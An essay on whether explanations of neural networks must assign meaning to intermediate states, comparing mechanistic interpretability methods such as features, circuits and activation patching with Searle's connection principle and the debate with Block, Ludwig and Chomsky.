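# Must explanations of neural networks give meaning to the steps between input and output?

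## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic training procedure adjusts these numbers over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The engineers who run the procedure therefore know how the network learned without knowing what it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes mechanistic interpretability as the branch that studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

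Researchers in this branch usually report a finding by saying what some internal state stands for. They might write that part of an image network detects wheels, or that a pattern in a language model represents Texas. This practice is older than the field's name. Barez and colleagues trace it to Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1986 described neurons that encoded interpretable features of concepts, and to studies around 2015 that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length in text.

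Must a good explanation of a neural network give its internal states a meaning? If so, what must connect those states to inputs and outputs for the meaning to be literal rather than metaphorical? Philosophers debated a similar question before modern networks existed. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, John Searle (1990) objected to psychologists and linguists who explained seeing and speaking by unconscious rules that nobody could ever become aware of. Searle was writing about the mind, and much of the difficulty in what follows is working out how far his objection applies to machines.

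### From input to output

A network consists of units, each holding one number, arranged in layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them into input units, which receive the information, output units, where the results appear, and hidden units in between. To get the numbers of one layer from those of the layer before, the computer works out

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of input numbers, $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each unit of the new layer, $b$ is a list of constants, and $f$ is a simple function applied to each entry separately. A common choice of $f$ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer takes $h$ as its input, with its own weights and constants, and so on up to the output. If the graph of $f$ were a straight line, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying by one table and then by another is the same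 as multiplying once by their product. In a language model, the input is text turned into numbers, and the output is a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next.

A network's intermediate states, or activations, are the numbers it computes between input and output. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that anyone can record every weight and activation, so networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

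### Features, circuits, labels and interventions

A feature is a property that a network's activations encode. It might be the presence of a curve in an image, or the fact that a word is a plural noun. The simplest guess would be that each unit encodes one property, and sometimes a unit does, but many units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for directions. If a layer has a thousand units, its activations are a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) separates the direction of a feature from its strength on a given input, and on this picture the activations are approximately a sum:

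$$a(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the number $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly its pattern is present in input $x$. A layer can hold more such directions than it has units, at the price of some interference between them. To find the directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Usage varies, however. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things that go by the name of feature, and finds in common only that a researcher can reach in and change them.

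A circuit is a set of features, and the weights between them, that carries out part of a computation. Chris Olah and colleagues made features and circuits into a research programme with their 2020 essay *Zoom In*. They hoped that an entire network might be broken down into features and circuits.

A label is a researcher's description of what a state stands for, and it can be wrong even when the state is real. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example in its title of a feature labeled "coffee" that also responds to coffins.

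An intervention changes an internal state during a run so that the researcher can see how later states and the output change. The crudest kind, ablation, switches a unit off. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain a subtler kind, activation patching, with an example about capitals. The researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which the model should complete with Berlin, but replaces one component's activations with those stored from the first run. If the answer changes to Paris, that component carries information the answer depends on.

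That is good evidence that the component matters, but weaker evidence about what it does, since several accounts of its function may predict the same change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that later components can partly compensate for one that a researcher has removed. The measured effect then combines the removed component's contribution with the later components' response.

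### An explanation that always exists

Any network's output for a given input can be explained by listing every multiplication and addition in order, without having to say what any intermediate state means. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this the straightforward explanation and observe that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input.

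The trace also explains very little. For a large model, it would run to billions of steps and cover only one input. Millière and Buckner think that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless, on its own, for explaining what the model does in a particular context. Simon and colleagues make a related point about theories of deep learning, comparing a theory that is too detailed to a map as large as the world.

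The most obvious problems with the trace are its length and its failure to cover other inputs. A short general description might fix both without saying what any state stands for, so the claim that the trace lacks meaning in particular needs an argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, but they also remark that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original file. A particular kind of compression is therefore needed, and whether that kind has to involve meaning is still open.

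Two definitions from within the field require an explanation to describe what happens inside the network, but neither, as worded, requires it to say what the internal states are about. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of variables inside the network and the causal routes between them. The explanation must point to particular places in the network, be built up from parts, predict what happens on new examples, and be testable by intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than matching outputs. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the states it gives for each layer match the network's own, a standard the full trace meets perfectly.

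*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares explanation by inputs and outputs alone to behaviourism, which tried to explain human conduct by stimulus and response and failed on language acquisition and working memory, among other things. Psychologists then turned to inner representations and information processing, and Davies and Khakzar see the study of networks making the same turn, with behavioural explanation as a complement. The comparison is a good reason to look inside networks, but a weaker reason to think that every step found there must have a meaning, because psychology adopted "representation" and "processing" together and the comparison does not show which of the two ideas explained what behaviourism could not.

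Whether explanations need meaningful steps is also separate from what makes a label correct. Someone can think that an explanation of a network needs no labels and still insist that a colleague who uses the label "wheel detector" should be able to justify it.

### Three senses of "meaningful"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which people use for at least three different things.

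A state may have content of its own, meaning that it is about something whether or not any observer treats it that way. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. According to Searle, such content has aspectual shape, that is, it presents its object in one particular way. For example, a person can want water without wanting H2O, even though water is H2O, and the difference is part of the desire itself.

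A state may instead carry information that the system uses. A state can also carry information that the system doesn't use. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. An observer with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. Hu and colleagues cite research on human vision in which researchers could read off an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people sorted the objects.

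The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions that make this sense more exact, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt them. First, the activations must correlate with the property. Second, the network must use the information, so that removing it worsens performance on the task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible. If a researcher takes activations from an input that has the property and patches them in while the network processes an input that lacks it, the network should become predictably more likely to treat the second input as though it had the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are willing to call the result intentionality, in the sense of aboutness, but explicitly make no claim about consciousness. Searle would not accept that meeting these conditions gives a network intrinsic intentionality.

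Finally, "meaningful" may just mean that people can describe the state in words they understand. In the 2020 article *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues ask whether networks consist of meaningful features, meaning features that track "articulable properties of images", and say their field is divided on the question. The forum post *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* identifies a related assumption in much work with sparse autoencoders, that each feature will make sense to a person in isolation.

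A network can encode properties that people can describe but that it does not use. For example, networks encode easily named grammatical properties that their task does not require. A network might also use concepts that people cannot describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts", which would matter to the network's computation but could not be translated into human terms. They do not claim that such concepts exist, but they say that interpretability would be in serious trouble if there were many.

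### One function, two sets of hidden states

A very small network shows how little the outputs settle. It takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. Let $f$ be a threshold that gives 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and let the two hidden units be

$$h_1 = f(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \qquad h_2 = f(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5).$$

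The unit $h_1$ is on when at least one bit is on, so it computes OR. The unit $h_2$ is on only when both bits are on, so it computes AND. The output is $h_1 - h_2$, which is easy to explain as OR with the case of both bits removed.

We can recode the hidden pair as $z_1 = 2h_1 + h_2$ and $z_2 = h_1 + h_2$, and set the output to $2z_1 - 3z_2$. This expands to $4h_1 + 2h_2 - 3h_1 - 3h_2$, which is $h_1 - h_2$ again.

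| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ (OR) | $h_2$ (AND) | $h_1 - h_2$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $2z_1 - 3z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The recoded network gives the same output as the original on every input. It doesn't need to compute OR and AND first if each hidden unit's function is a staircase with two steps instead of one, since the units can then compute $z_1$ and $z_2$ directly from $x_1 + x_2$. But the new states don't have obvious names. With some effort, a person notices that $z_2$ counts the ones in the input. The best description of $z_1$ is something like "the number of ones, plus one more if there are any", which is accurate, but nobody would have thought of it as a concept beforehand.

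Interventions distinguish the two networks, but only partly. On the input (0, 1), the original network outputs 1. If we force $h_2$ from 0 to 1, the output falls to 0, as we would predict from the label "both bits are on". In the recoded network, the hidden pair only takes the values (0, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Any two of these differ in both numbers, so changing one unit alone always produces a state that no input produces. If we raise $z_2$ from 1 to 2 on the input (0, 1), the output is −2, which the label "number of ones" doesn't help us predict. The original network can have the same problem. If we force $h_1$ to 0 on the input (1, 1), the network has AND without OR and outputs −1.

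But the contrast depends on changing single units. Since $h_1 = z_1 - z_2$ and $h_2 = 2z_2 - z_1$, both OR and AND are still directions in the recoded network, and adding 1 to both $z_1$ and $z_2$ has the same effect as switching on $h_2$ did in the original. Likewise, $2h_1 + h_2$ was already a direction in the original network. Hu and colleagues describe the same difficulty at full scale, noting that the features a sparse autoencoder finds are not the only way to divide up a network's activity. Researchers have since proved much broader results about how many explanations can fit one network.

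### Four positions

Four answers recur in arguments about cases like this one.

- *Searle's connection principle* holds that an unconscious state has real content only if it could in principle become conscious. It is a claim about consciousness, and it lays down no condition about inputs and outputs.
- *The input-output test* allows a label for an intermediate state only if inputs that fit the label produce the state, and changing the state changes the output as the label predicts. It is an adaptation of Searle's principle, which keeps the demand that hidden content connect to something beyond itself but puts inputs and outputs where Searle put consciousness.
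- *The endpoints-only view* holds that only inputs and outputs need meaning. What lies between them may be mere mechanism, and an explanation may treat it that way.
- *The meaningful-steps view* holds that nobody has explained a network until they have given its intermediate states meanings. Predicting the outputs correctly is not enough, and neither is recording all the arithmetic.

The endpoints-only view and the meaningful-steps view contradict each other. The input-output test is compatible with either, because it only sets a standard for labels that someone has already decided to use. Its two halves correspond to things researchers already measure. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes that a faithful description of a feature should cover both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the output, and scores descriptions separately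 on each. Descriptions drawn from the most strongly activating inputs were usually better than descriptions drawn from the feature's effects at identifying what activates it, but generally worse at capturing how it changes the model's text. A label can therefore pass one half of the test and fail the other, and researchers who check only the inputs will miss failures on the output side.

On the endpoints-only view, both small networks compute exclusive-or, and nothing between input and output needs a meaning. Someone who holds the meaningful-steps view can explain the original network in terms of OR and AND, but for the recoded one must either translate back into those terms or accept the clumsy description of $z_1$ as a meaning. The input-output test supports the labels OR and AND as long as the interventions stay within states that the network really reaches, but it gives no clear result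 for $z_1$ or $z_2$ taken singly. The recoding makes no difference under Searle's principle. Nobody supposes that either pair of hidden units could become conscious, so on Searle's account neither pair has content of its own, and saying that $h_1$ stands for OR is as-if intentionality, like saying that a plant seeks the light.

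## An eye reflex and Searle's argument against hidden rules

People can read while shaking their heads because their eyes turn in the opposite direction to the head. This is called the vestibulo-ocular reflex. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle (1992) uses it as an example of a process that looks like rule-following but whose internal steps, in his view, have no meaning. The example suits his purpose because physiologists know roughly how the reflex works, while they don't know this about most things that psychologists explain by unconscious rules.

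On page 235 he gives the tempting explanation. The brain unconsciously follows a rule: move the eyes in their sockets by an equal and opposite amount to the head, so that the image on the retina stays still. If the head turns with angular velocity $v$, the eyes should turn relative to the head with velocity

$$e = -g\,v$$

where the gain $g$ is close to 1. The rule is not trivial. An owl's eyes are fixed in their sockets, so an owl has to keep its view steady by moving its head. The rule also covers head movements that the person has never made before, and experience can modify it. Spectacles that magnify the scene twofold make the image slide about twice as far for the same turn of the head, so $g$ would have to rise towards 2 to hold the image still. The reflex does adapt to magnifying and miniaturizing spectacles. Complex, flexible, goal-directed behaviour of this kind is what usually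 persuades psychologists that there is an unconscious rule.

The physical process seems less like thought. When the head turns, fluid moves in the semicircular canals of the inner ear and sets off nerve impulses, which enter the brain along the eighth cranial nerve. They follow two parallel pathways through the brain stem and cerebellum, only one of which can adapt with experience. Motor neurons then drive the eye muscles, and feedback corrects errors. On page 236 Searle replaces the rule with a hardware account and a functional account. The hardware account is that this mechanism moves the eyeballs when someone looks at an object while their head is moving. The functional account is that the movement keeps the retinal image stable, which improves vision.

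But the wiring alone doesn't show that the reflex follows no rule. Searle believes that neurons also cause every conscious thought, so in principle a complete hardware account could also be given of a person who deliberately follows a rule. He needs another reason to say that this person really follows a rule and the reflex doesn't, and he finds it in the connection principle.

### The argument in six steps

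Searle first set out the argument in 1990, in six steps. The book has seven because he lists the claim that unconscious beliefs and desires are literally mental as a separate step. The six-step version is as follows.

1. Intrinsic intentionality differs from as-if intentionality, and only the intrinsic kind is mental. Water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest route and working out the size of the rocks. If that counted as mental, everything would.
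2. Every intrinsically intentional state has an aspectual shape. Someone can believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without believing that the tallest iron structure built in France before 1900 is in the French capital, although the tower and the city are the same. The aspect has to matter to the person who has the belief.
3. Third-person facts cannot fully characterize aspectual shape. These are the facts that an outside observer could record, such as a person's behaviour or the firing of their neurons.
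4. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists entirely of neurophysiology. A man in dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, but nothing is going on in his head except neural events.
5. An unconscious intentional state is therefore a possible conscious thought or experience.
6. What exists while the state is unconscious is a feature of the brain that is capable of causing conscious thoughts.

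The sleeper's belief has an aspectual shape, but if only neurons are present, and no facts about neurons amount to an aspectual shape, it is hard to see where the shape comes from. Searle answers that the belief has its shape because the neurons could cause a conscious thought with that shape. He compares this on page 172 to a bottle of poison, which is still poison while it sits on the shelf. The neurons may never cause such a thought, since repression or brain damage can block it permanently.

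Searle calls many brain states nonconscious rather than unconscious. The fatty insulation around nerve fibres, for example, helps to produce thoughts but could never be a thought. What he calls a "deep unconscious" state would have content but could not become conscious even in principle, and he concludes on page 162 that no such states exist.

The eye-movement rule would have to be one of them. A physiologist can consciously think of the rule, but that thought is a different state from whatever happens in the brain stem when the physiologist's head turns. Fodor and Lepore point out in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that the principle conflicts with ordinary psychology only if it is about the very state at work, not another state with the same content.

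### Can outside facts fix an aspectual shape?

The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that third-person facts cannot fully characterize aspectual shape. If neurons alone could give a state its aspectual shape, the sleeper's neurons would be enough, and we would not need consciousness to explain that shape.

Searle defends this step on pages 157 and 158. Anyone who looks for water is also looking for H2O, so their behaviour doesn't show which of the two they want. Asking them doesn't settle it either, because they may say yes to "water" and no to "H2O", but an observer still has to establish what they mean by those words. Searle then imagines a perfect science of the brain and a "brain-o-scope" with which an observer could detect a desire for water and not for H2O. The observer would still have to infer the desire from the neurons, using some law that connects neurons to desires.

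On page 163 Searle applies the same reasoning to a zombie, a creature that behaves as we do but has no conscious states. Engineers could program it to say that it wants water and not H2O. But Searle, borrowing an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine, says there would be no fact about what the zombie meant by either word, and therefore no aspectual shape or intentionality.

In *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, Ludwig (1993) accepts the connection principle but thinks Searle's argument for it fails. The argument depends on the claim that the sleeper's neurons are insufficient for aspectual shape, and Ludwig asks what "insufficient" means here.

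Perhaps it means that no description of neurons logically entails a description of content. That may be true, but it is equally true of someone who is awake and consciously thirsty, and nobody concludes that their thirst lacks an aspectual shape. Their neurons can cause the thirst to have its shape even if no description of the neurons entails that it does. If so, the sleeper's neurons can do the same, and we don't have to bring in consciousness.

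Perhaps, then, it means that the neurons don't cause aspectual shape. If that holds for all neurons, conscious thoughts have no aspectual shape either, and Searle contradicts his statement that neurophysiological facts are always causally sufficient for mental facts. If it holds only for the neurons that underlie unconscious states, Searle has assumed what he set out to prove, because people who believe in deep unconscious rules think those neurons are sufficient for aspectual shape.

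The brain-o-scope example has the same weakness. We would have to infer a desire from the instrument's reading whether or not the person was conscious of it, so the need for inference can't distinguish conscious desires from unconscious ones. Ludwig's objection looks decisive against the argument, but it doesn't refute the principle. A reader who accepts Searle's claim that something must be added to the neurons may still wonder why it has to be consciousness. Fodor and Lepore complain that he offers no positive account of the link. Ludwig notes that Searle himself described the argument as explanatory, not demonstrative.

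Part of step 3 still holds, because behaviour often fits more than one content. The rule behind the reflex could be "turn the eyes exactly as fast as the head, in the opposite direction" or "keep the image still". Without spectacles, both rules produce the same eye movements, but with magnifying spectacles they produce different ones. If $g$ rises above 1 as the person gets used to the lenses, the eyes are no longer matching the head's speed, and "keep the image still" is the better description. So an outside observer can sometimes choose between two contents without asking what anyone is conscious of. No such experiment separates water from H2O, since no glass contains one without the other. Searle's gap is therefore real for descriptions that always apply together, but much narrower when one can apply without the other.

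### Turning the explanation round

Searle calls the change from a hidden rule to hardware plus function an inversion, and he models it on biology. People once said that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun in order to survive. Searle instead says (pp. 229–230) that varying secretion of the hormone auxin causes the leaves to turn, and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Survival was the goal that caused the turning in the old explanation, but it is only an effect of the turning in the new one.

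The same inversion applies to the reflex. The inverted explanation treats a stable image as the result of the canals, nerves and muscles moving the eyes, rather than as the aim that guides the movement. Nothing in the mechanism has to represent that result in advance.

Searle wants to treat perception in the same way, but his replacement explanation is much less complete there. In the Ponzo illusion, two parallel lines of equal length lie between converging lines, and the upper one looks longer. According to the standard explanation, the viewer unconsciously infers from the converging lines that the upper line is farther away, and then infers from its distance that it must be larger. Searle says instead that we consciously see the line as farther away and larger, and that the brain works in a way that produces this experience. He admits that the brain mechanism is largely unknown. So the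 inversion, which replaced a supposed cause of the reflex with a known one, only removes the supposed cause of the illusion, and the real one remains to be discovered. Searle had already written in 1990 that what looks like psychology is sometimes better understood as speculation about neurophysiology.

The functional half of the explanation also needs care, because Searle doesn't think functions exist in nature in addition to causes. A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and exerts a gravitational pull on the moon, and all three are causal facts. He argues on page 238 that we call only the pumping the heart's function because we care about staying alive. If we cared only about the thumping, we would have a different idea of what hearts do and of what heart disease is.

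Searle says the same about success and failure. A belief can be false and a driver can break a rule, and for Searle these standards are part of the belief or the rule-following itself. A reflex that lets the image slip violates no standard of its own. We judge that it works badly because we want to see well. Searle finds an example of this in the physiologist Lisberger, who writes that an accurate reflex is important because we require stable images for good vision. Here "accurate" and "good" express what people need from their eyes.

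Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, finds this absurd. He argues that if functions depend on our interests, a biologist who thinks eagles' wings are adaptations for flying is no closer to the truth than one who thinks they are racks for displaying feathers. But Searle can answer that whether flight or display helped eagles survive is a causal question, and that his own functional account of plants makes the same kind of causal claim. He can let biologists debate which effect mattered to survival, and say that only the judgment that the wings are for survival depends on the observer.

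### Processes that connect contents without having any

Older psychologists used a principle of resemblance to explain why seeing one thing can remind a person of another that resembles it. Searle points out (pp. 239–240) that the principle can be correct without being a rule that the person follows. The person has a perception and then a thought, and nothing between them needs to have the content "if this resembles that, think of that".

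Searle calls processes "association patterns" if they link mental contents to stimuli, to behaviour or to one another but have no mental content themselves. In his plainest example, eating too much pizza always gives someone a stomachache. The pattern is reliable, but the person isn't obeying an instruction to get one.

Searle thinks that the phrase "mental process" makes this possibility easy to miss. Humming a tune silently is a mental process because it has mental content. The brain activity that produces a visual experience is a mental process in another sense, because its result is mental. It takes a further argument to show that the activity itself contains information, inferences or rules. On page 245 he points out that people can see red and blue but not infrared. Nobody explains this by a hidden rule against seeing infrared, so he asks why linguists should explain the limits on learnable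 languages by hidden rules of grammar.

Searle says on page 246 that a system with meaningful input and output need not have meaningful steps in between, although we tend to suppose it must. He counts it in favour of some neural networks of the time that they show how a system could do without meaning in the middle. This is as near as he comes to the endpoints-only view, but he is only rejecting an inference. He says in the same passage that many cognitive processes are meaningful, so someone who agrees with him still has to find out whether each process is an association pattern or something more.

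### Predicting the pattern is not enough

Searle's standard for the "something more" is that the content of a rule must help to cause the behaviour it describes. British drivers, for example, keep to the left because they follow the rule "drive on the left". The rule isn't the only cause, since nobody goes for a drive just to obey it.

On page 242 Searle recalls applying this standard in 1976 to Noam Chomsky's theory of unconscious grammatical rules. He had argued that a rule must do more than predict the right patterns, and that there must also be evidence that its specific content, its aspectual shape, played a causal role in the behaviour. Chomsky accepted the requirement with qualifications, but they disagreed about what would satisfy it.

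A variation on the driving example shows why the word "specific" matters. Suppose one driver in Britain follows the rule "drive on the left" and another follows the rule "keep my seat next to the middle of the road". British cars have the steering wheel on the right, so the two drive identically, and a record of their journeys would fit either rule. If each then drives a French car in Britain, with the wheel on the left, the first stays on the left and the second moves to the right, into oncoming traffic. Both rules correctly predicted how each driver drove in the British car, but only one of them produced that driver's behaviour.

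Searle's own theory has difficulty with this requirement. On page 166 he describes a man who crawls about on the floor after a hypnotic trance, explaining that he may have lost his watch. The real reason is that the hypnotist told him to crawl, and Searle agrees that the man unconsciously intends to obey. For that intention to explain the crawling, its content must be active while the man is crawling. Yet on Searle's account, the only thing in the man's head that corresponds to the intention at that moment is neurophysiology, which as such has no aspectual shape.

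*Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) makes this objection, arguing that Searle in effect admits that unconscious states lack the aspectual shape they would need to explain what people do. Prata's *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente* likewise argues that nothing unconscious could cause behaviour as a mental state if aspectual shape never exists in objective phenomena. González-Castán's *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality* (1999) sees no need to call these brain mechanisms mental states. If that is right, many ordinary unconscious beliefs must be rejected as mental states, along with the eye-movement rule. It is reasonable to demand that content be causally effective, but that demand fits badly with a theory on which content is only potential whenever a person isn't conscious of it.

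### The reflex without consciousness

If we set consciousness aside, we must also set aside intrinsic intentionality, since Searle gives it no other basis. We can keep his warning against inferring that the steps between input and output have meaning because the input and output do, since that warning never depended on consciousness. We can also keep his requirement that content be causally effective, provided that "content" now means only what a label attributes to a state. This requirement then becomes the output half of the input-output test, which is an adaptation that Searle did not propose.

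Searle would probably object that the result is worthless. He argues on pages 245 and 246 that as-if intentional states explain nothing, because they aren't real and have no causal powers. This is a good objection if we say only that a system behaves as if it followed a rule. It is weaker against a label that has passed the test, because the activation behind the label is real and one of its effects has been measured by intervention. Such a label resembles what Searle calls a functional description, which puts a causal relation into words that reflect somebody's interests. Whoever chose the words then also sets the standard of error. When a feature that a researcher calls "coffee" responds to coffins, the label is wrong, but the network hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

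The reflex shows how far the adapted test departs from Searle's original principle. We can label the signal in the nerve from the inner ear "the head is turning". Turning the head produces this signal, but doctors can also produce it while the head is still by running warm or cold water into one ear, which moves the fluid in a canal of the inner ear. The eyes then drift as they would if the head were turning, so the label correctly predicts the output. Under Searle's principle, the signal still has no content, because nobody could become conscious of it as a thought about their head.

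The water test also suggests another label, "the fluid in the canal is moving". This label fits the input better, because it is true both when the head turns and when a doctor uses water, but "the head is turning" makes better sense of the output, because the eye movement is useful only if the head is turning. Nothing in the nerve requires us to prefer either label. As Searle predicted, our interests can influence the choice, since a physiologist may choose "the head is turning" simply because the reflex matters to us as an aid to vision.

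Someone who holds the endpoints-only view can leave out both labels and say that the head turns, the eyes turn back, and the nerve is part of the mechanism. A defender of the meaningful-steps view might reply that Searle's own hardware account also relies on meaning. He puts "learn" and "commands" in quotation marks, but he writes of signals and error correction without them, and something is an error only by comparison with what ought to have happened. Searle can answer that we supply the "ought", and that the chain from fluid to nerve to muscle explains each movement of the eyes without it. The chain doesn't explain why the nerve and the muscles are connected so that the eyes turn at a speed that suits a turning head. To explain that, a biologist has to mention the head, the image and the advantage of seeing clearly. But the biologist can do so when describing how the reflex evolved and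 how it adapts, without claiming that any signal in the nerve is about them.

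## A pronunciation rule and the replies to Searle

In many English accents, the "ng" in "singer" is a single sound made at the back of the mouth, while "finger" has that sound followed by a hard g. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Ned Block (1990) gives a rule for words ending in "nger". The "ng" is soft, as in "singer", if the word comes from a verb ending in "ng", and otherwise it is hard, as in "finger". "Singer" comes from "sing", but English has no verb "fing" for "finger" to come from.

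Block uses an invented verb, "to bling", which means to look under tables, to test whether speakers have simply memorised how each word sounds. When asked what to call someone who blings, speakers of such an accent say "blinger" with a soft g. They can't have memorised a word they have never heard, so they must have something more than a list. Most of them couldn't say what it is, and if it is a rule, it looks like one of the deep unconscious rules that Searle thinks cannot exist.

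Block admits that there is no strong evidence that speakers have this rule in their heads. Another rule, to say the verb as usual and then add "er", gives the same result. "Bling" has a soft ending, so "blinger" does too. The two rules would give different results if a speaker learned "bling" from someone whose accent ends it with a hard g, and copied that ending. Block's rule would still make "blinger" soft, but the other would make it hard.

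But Searle's objection doesn't depend on how good such evidence is. His six-step argument concludes that something in the brain can be an unconscious rule only if it could become conscious. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the argument in 1990 with commentaries by Block and others, and Searle answered them in the same issue. He was still defending the principle in *Consciousness, attention and the Connection Principle* (1993) and *Consciousness, the brain and the connection principle* (1995).

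### More Conscious People

Searle says that an unconscious mental state must be accessible to consciousness "in principle", and he explains this phrase with a science fiction example. Suppose that everyone who wants water has the same brain configuration. Some people have the configuration and go looking for water, but their brains are built so that they can never become aware of wanting it. Searle still says that they unconsciously want water, because the configuration can cause a conscious desire even though something in their brains blocks it. He compares them to patients with blindsight, who respond to things that they say they cannot see.

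Block calls these people the Less Conscious People and also imagines More Conscious People. Some of the More Conscious People speak with the "finger" and "singer" accent and are conscious of using the rule. They have a certain brain state when they use it, and ordinary speakers of the accent have the same state. By Searle's reasoning, that state can cause conscious rule-following, since it does so in the More Conscious People, and something in ordinary speakers must be blocking it. The rule is then accessible to consciousness in principle, so the connection principle no longer excludes it. Block points out that we could tell the same story about any unconscious rule in cognitive science.

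Searle could reply that people who are consciously thirsty exist and the More Conscious People don't. But then whether someone's brain state is a desire for water would depend on what other people are like. If everyone else died, the Less Conscious People would stop wanting water without any change in their brains. He might instead say that ordinary speakers lack the machinery for becoming conscious of the rule, which is different from having it blocked. But he describes the Less Conscious People as healthy people whose brains are constructed that way, so this reply would imply that they don't want water either. In his 1992 book, the objection Searle credits to Block is about zombies, and he doesn't discuss the More Conscious People.

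### Access and experience

Block also thinks that people use the word "conscious" to make two different claims. Block (1995) later named the two senses in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. A state is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning and for guiding what a person says and does. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to see red.

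If Searle means access by "consciousness", the connection principle says that a state has content only if the systems for reasoning and reporting could reach it. Block sees no reason to believe this, because two states could be exactly alike in themselves even if one is connected to those systems and the other only to other parts of the mind. Searle rejects the picture of unconscious thoughts as fish deep in the sea, which have the same shape there as at the surface. Block replies that the picture is good if consciousness is only access, since a state needn't change when another system detects it.

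If Searle means experience, Block asks how he knows that nobody experiences the rules he objects to. In one experiment, people heard a different programme in each ear and attended to only one. They could report little about the other beyond details such as whether the voice was male or female, yet its content affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they were following. Their inability to report the second programme doesn't prove that they had no experience of understanding it. Block thinks Searle has to prove that such experience is absent, because Searle is the one who wants cognitive scientists to change what they do.

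Block's other example is a driver who arrives at work on "automatic pilot" and remembers nothing of the trip. Searle replied in 1990 that there is no access sense of consciousness, and that Block had confused inattention with unconsciousness. He argued that a driver who was totally unconscious of the traffic would crash. Searle compared the driver's awareness of the road to his own faint awareness of the shirt on his neck, and contrasted this with the secretion of enzymes in his stomach, of which he has no awareness.

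This is a good answer about the driver, but it makes the headphones harder to explain. If people can have experiences that they barely notice and don't remember, their failure to report something is weak evidence that they didn't experience it. Searle thinks it is a mistake even to ask how we know that door knobs aren't conscious. The question is more reasonable for a pronunciation rule, because the rule, if there is one, operates in the brain of someone who is awake and talking. If speakers did faintly experience the rule, the connection principle would allow it, and Searle would have to give up only his conclusion that linguists must do without such rules.

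### The best theory of what Jones says

Searle had asked Noam Chomsky for evidence that the specific content of a grammatical rule helps to cause what people say. Chomsky answered, in a 1986 book that Searle quotes, that a good theory is all the evidence anyone needs. In Chomsky's view, we may say that certain rules are among the causes of Jones's behaviour if the best explanation of how Jones speaks and understands English depends on attributing those rules to Jones.

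They disagreed mainly about universal grammar, the principles that Chomsky believes all human languages share as a matter of biological necessity. Children learn the language around them from poor examples and without special instruction, and they cannot learn some logically possible languages. Chomsky infers that children are born with a device for acquiring language, and that it consists partly of unconscious rules.

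Searle accepts everything except the rules. He imagines that children can learn only languages with some formal property F. That would be evidence that the device lets them learn only F languages. Adding that each child unconsciously follows the rule "learn F languages and don't learn non-F languages" wouldn't let us predict anything new.

Searle makes the same point with infrared. Nobody explains people's inability to see it by a "universal visual grammar" containing the rule "If it is infrared, don't see it", but Searle thinks the evidence for such a rule would have the same form as the evidence for universal grammar. In his view, a brain mechanism produces the pattern, and the pattern is not a further cause. He says that Chomsky's appeal to the best theory assumes that a theory may contain deep unconscious rules, which is what he disputes.

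The parallel works well against a rule that merely restates a limit. Pigments in the eye explain why people can't see infrared, and the explanation involves only wavelengths. The pronunciation of "blinger" is harder to explain this way. If speakers had read that a blinger is a kind of fish, Block's rule predicts that they would pronounce it with a hard g, because the word would no longer come from a verb. If speakers do pronounce the same letters differently in the two cases, something in their brains must register where the word came from, and no filter on letters or sounds could do that. This would be good evidence for an internal state that carries information about verbs, but weaker evidence for a stored rule for pronouncing words derived from them.

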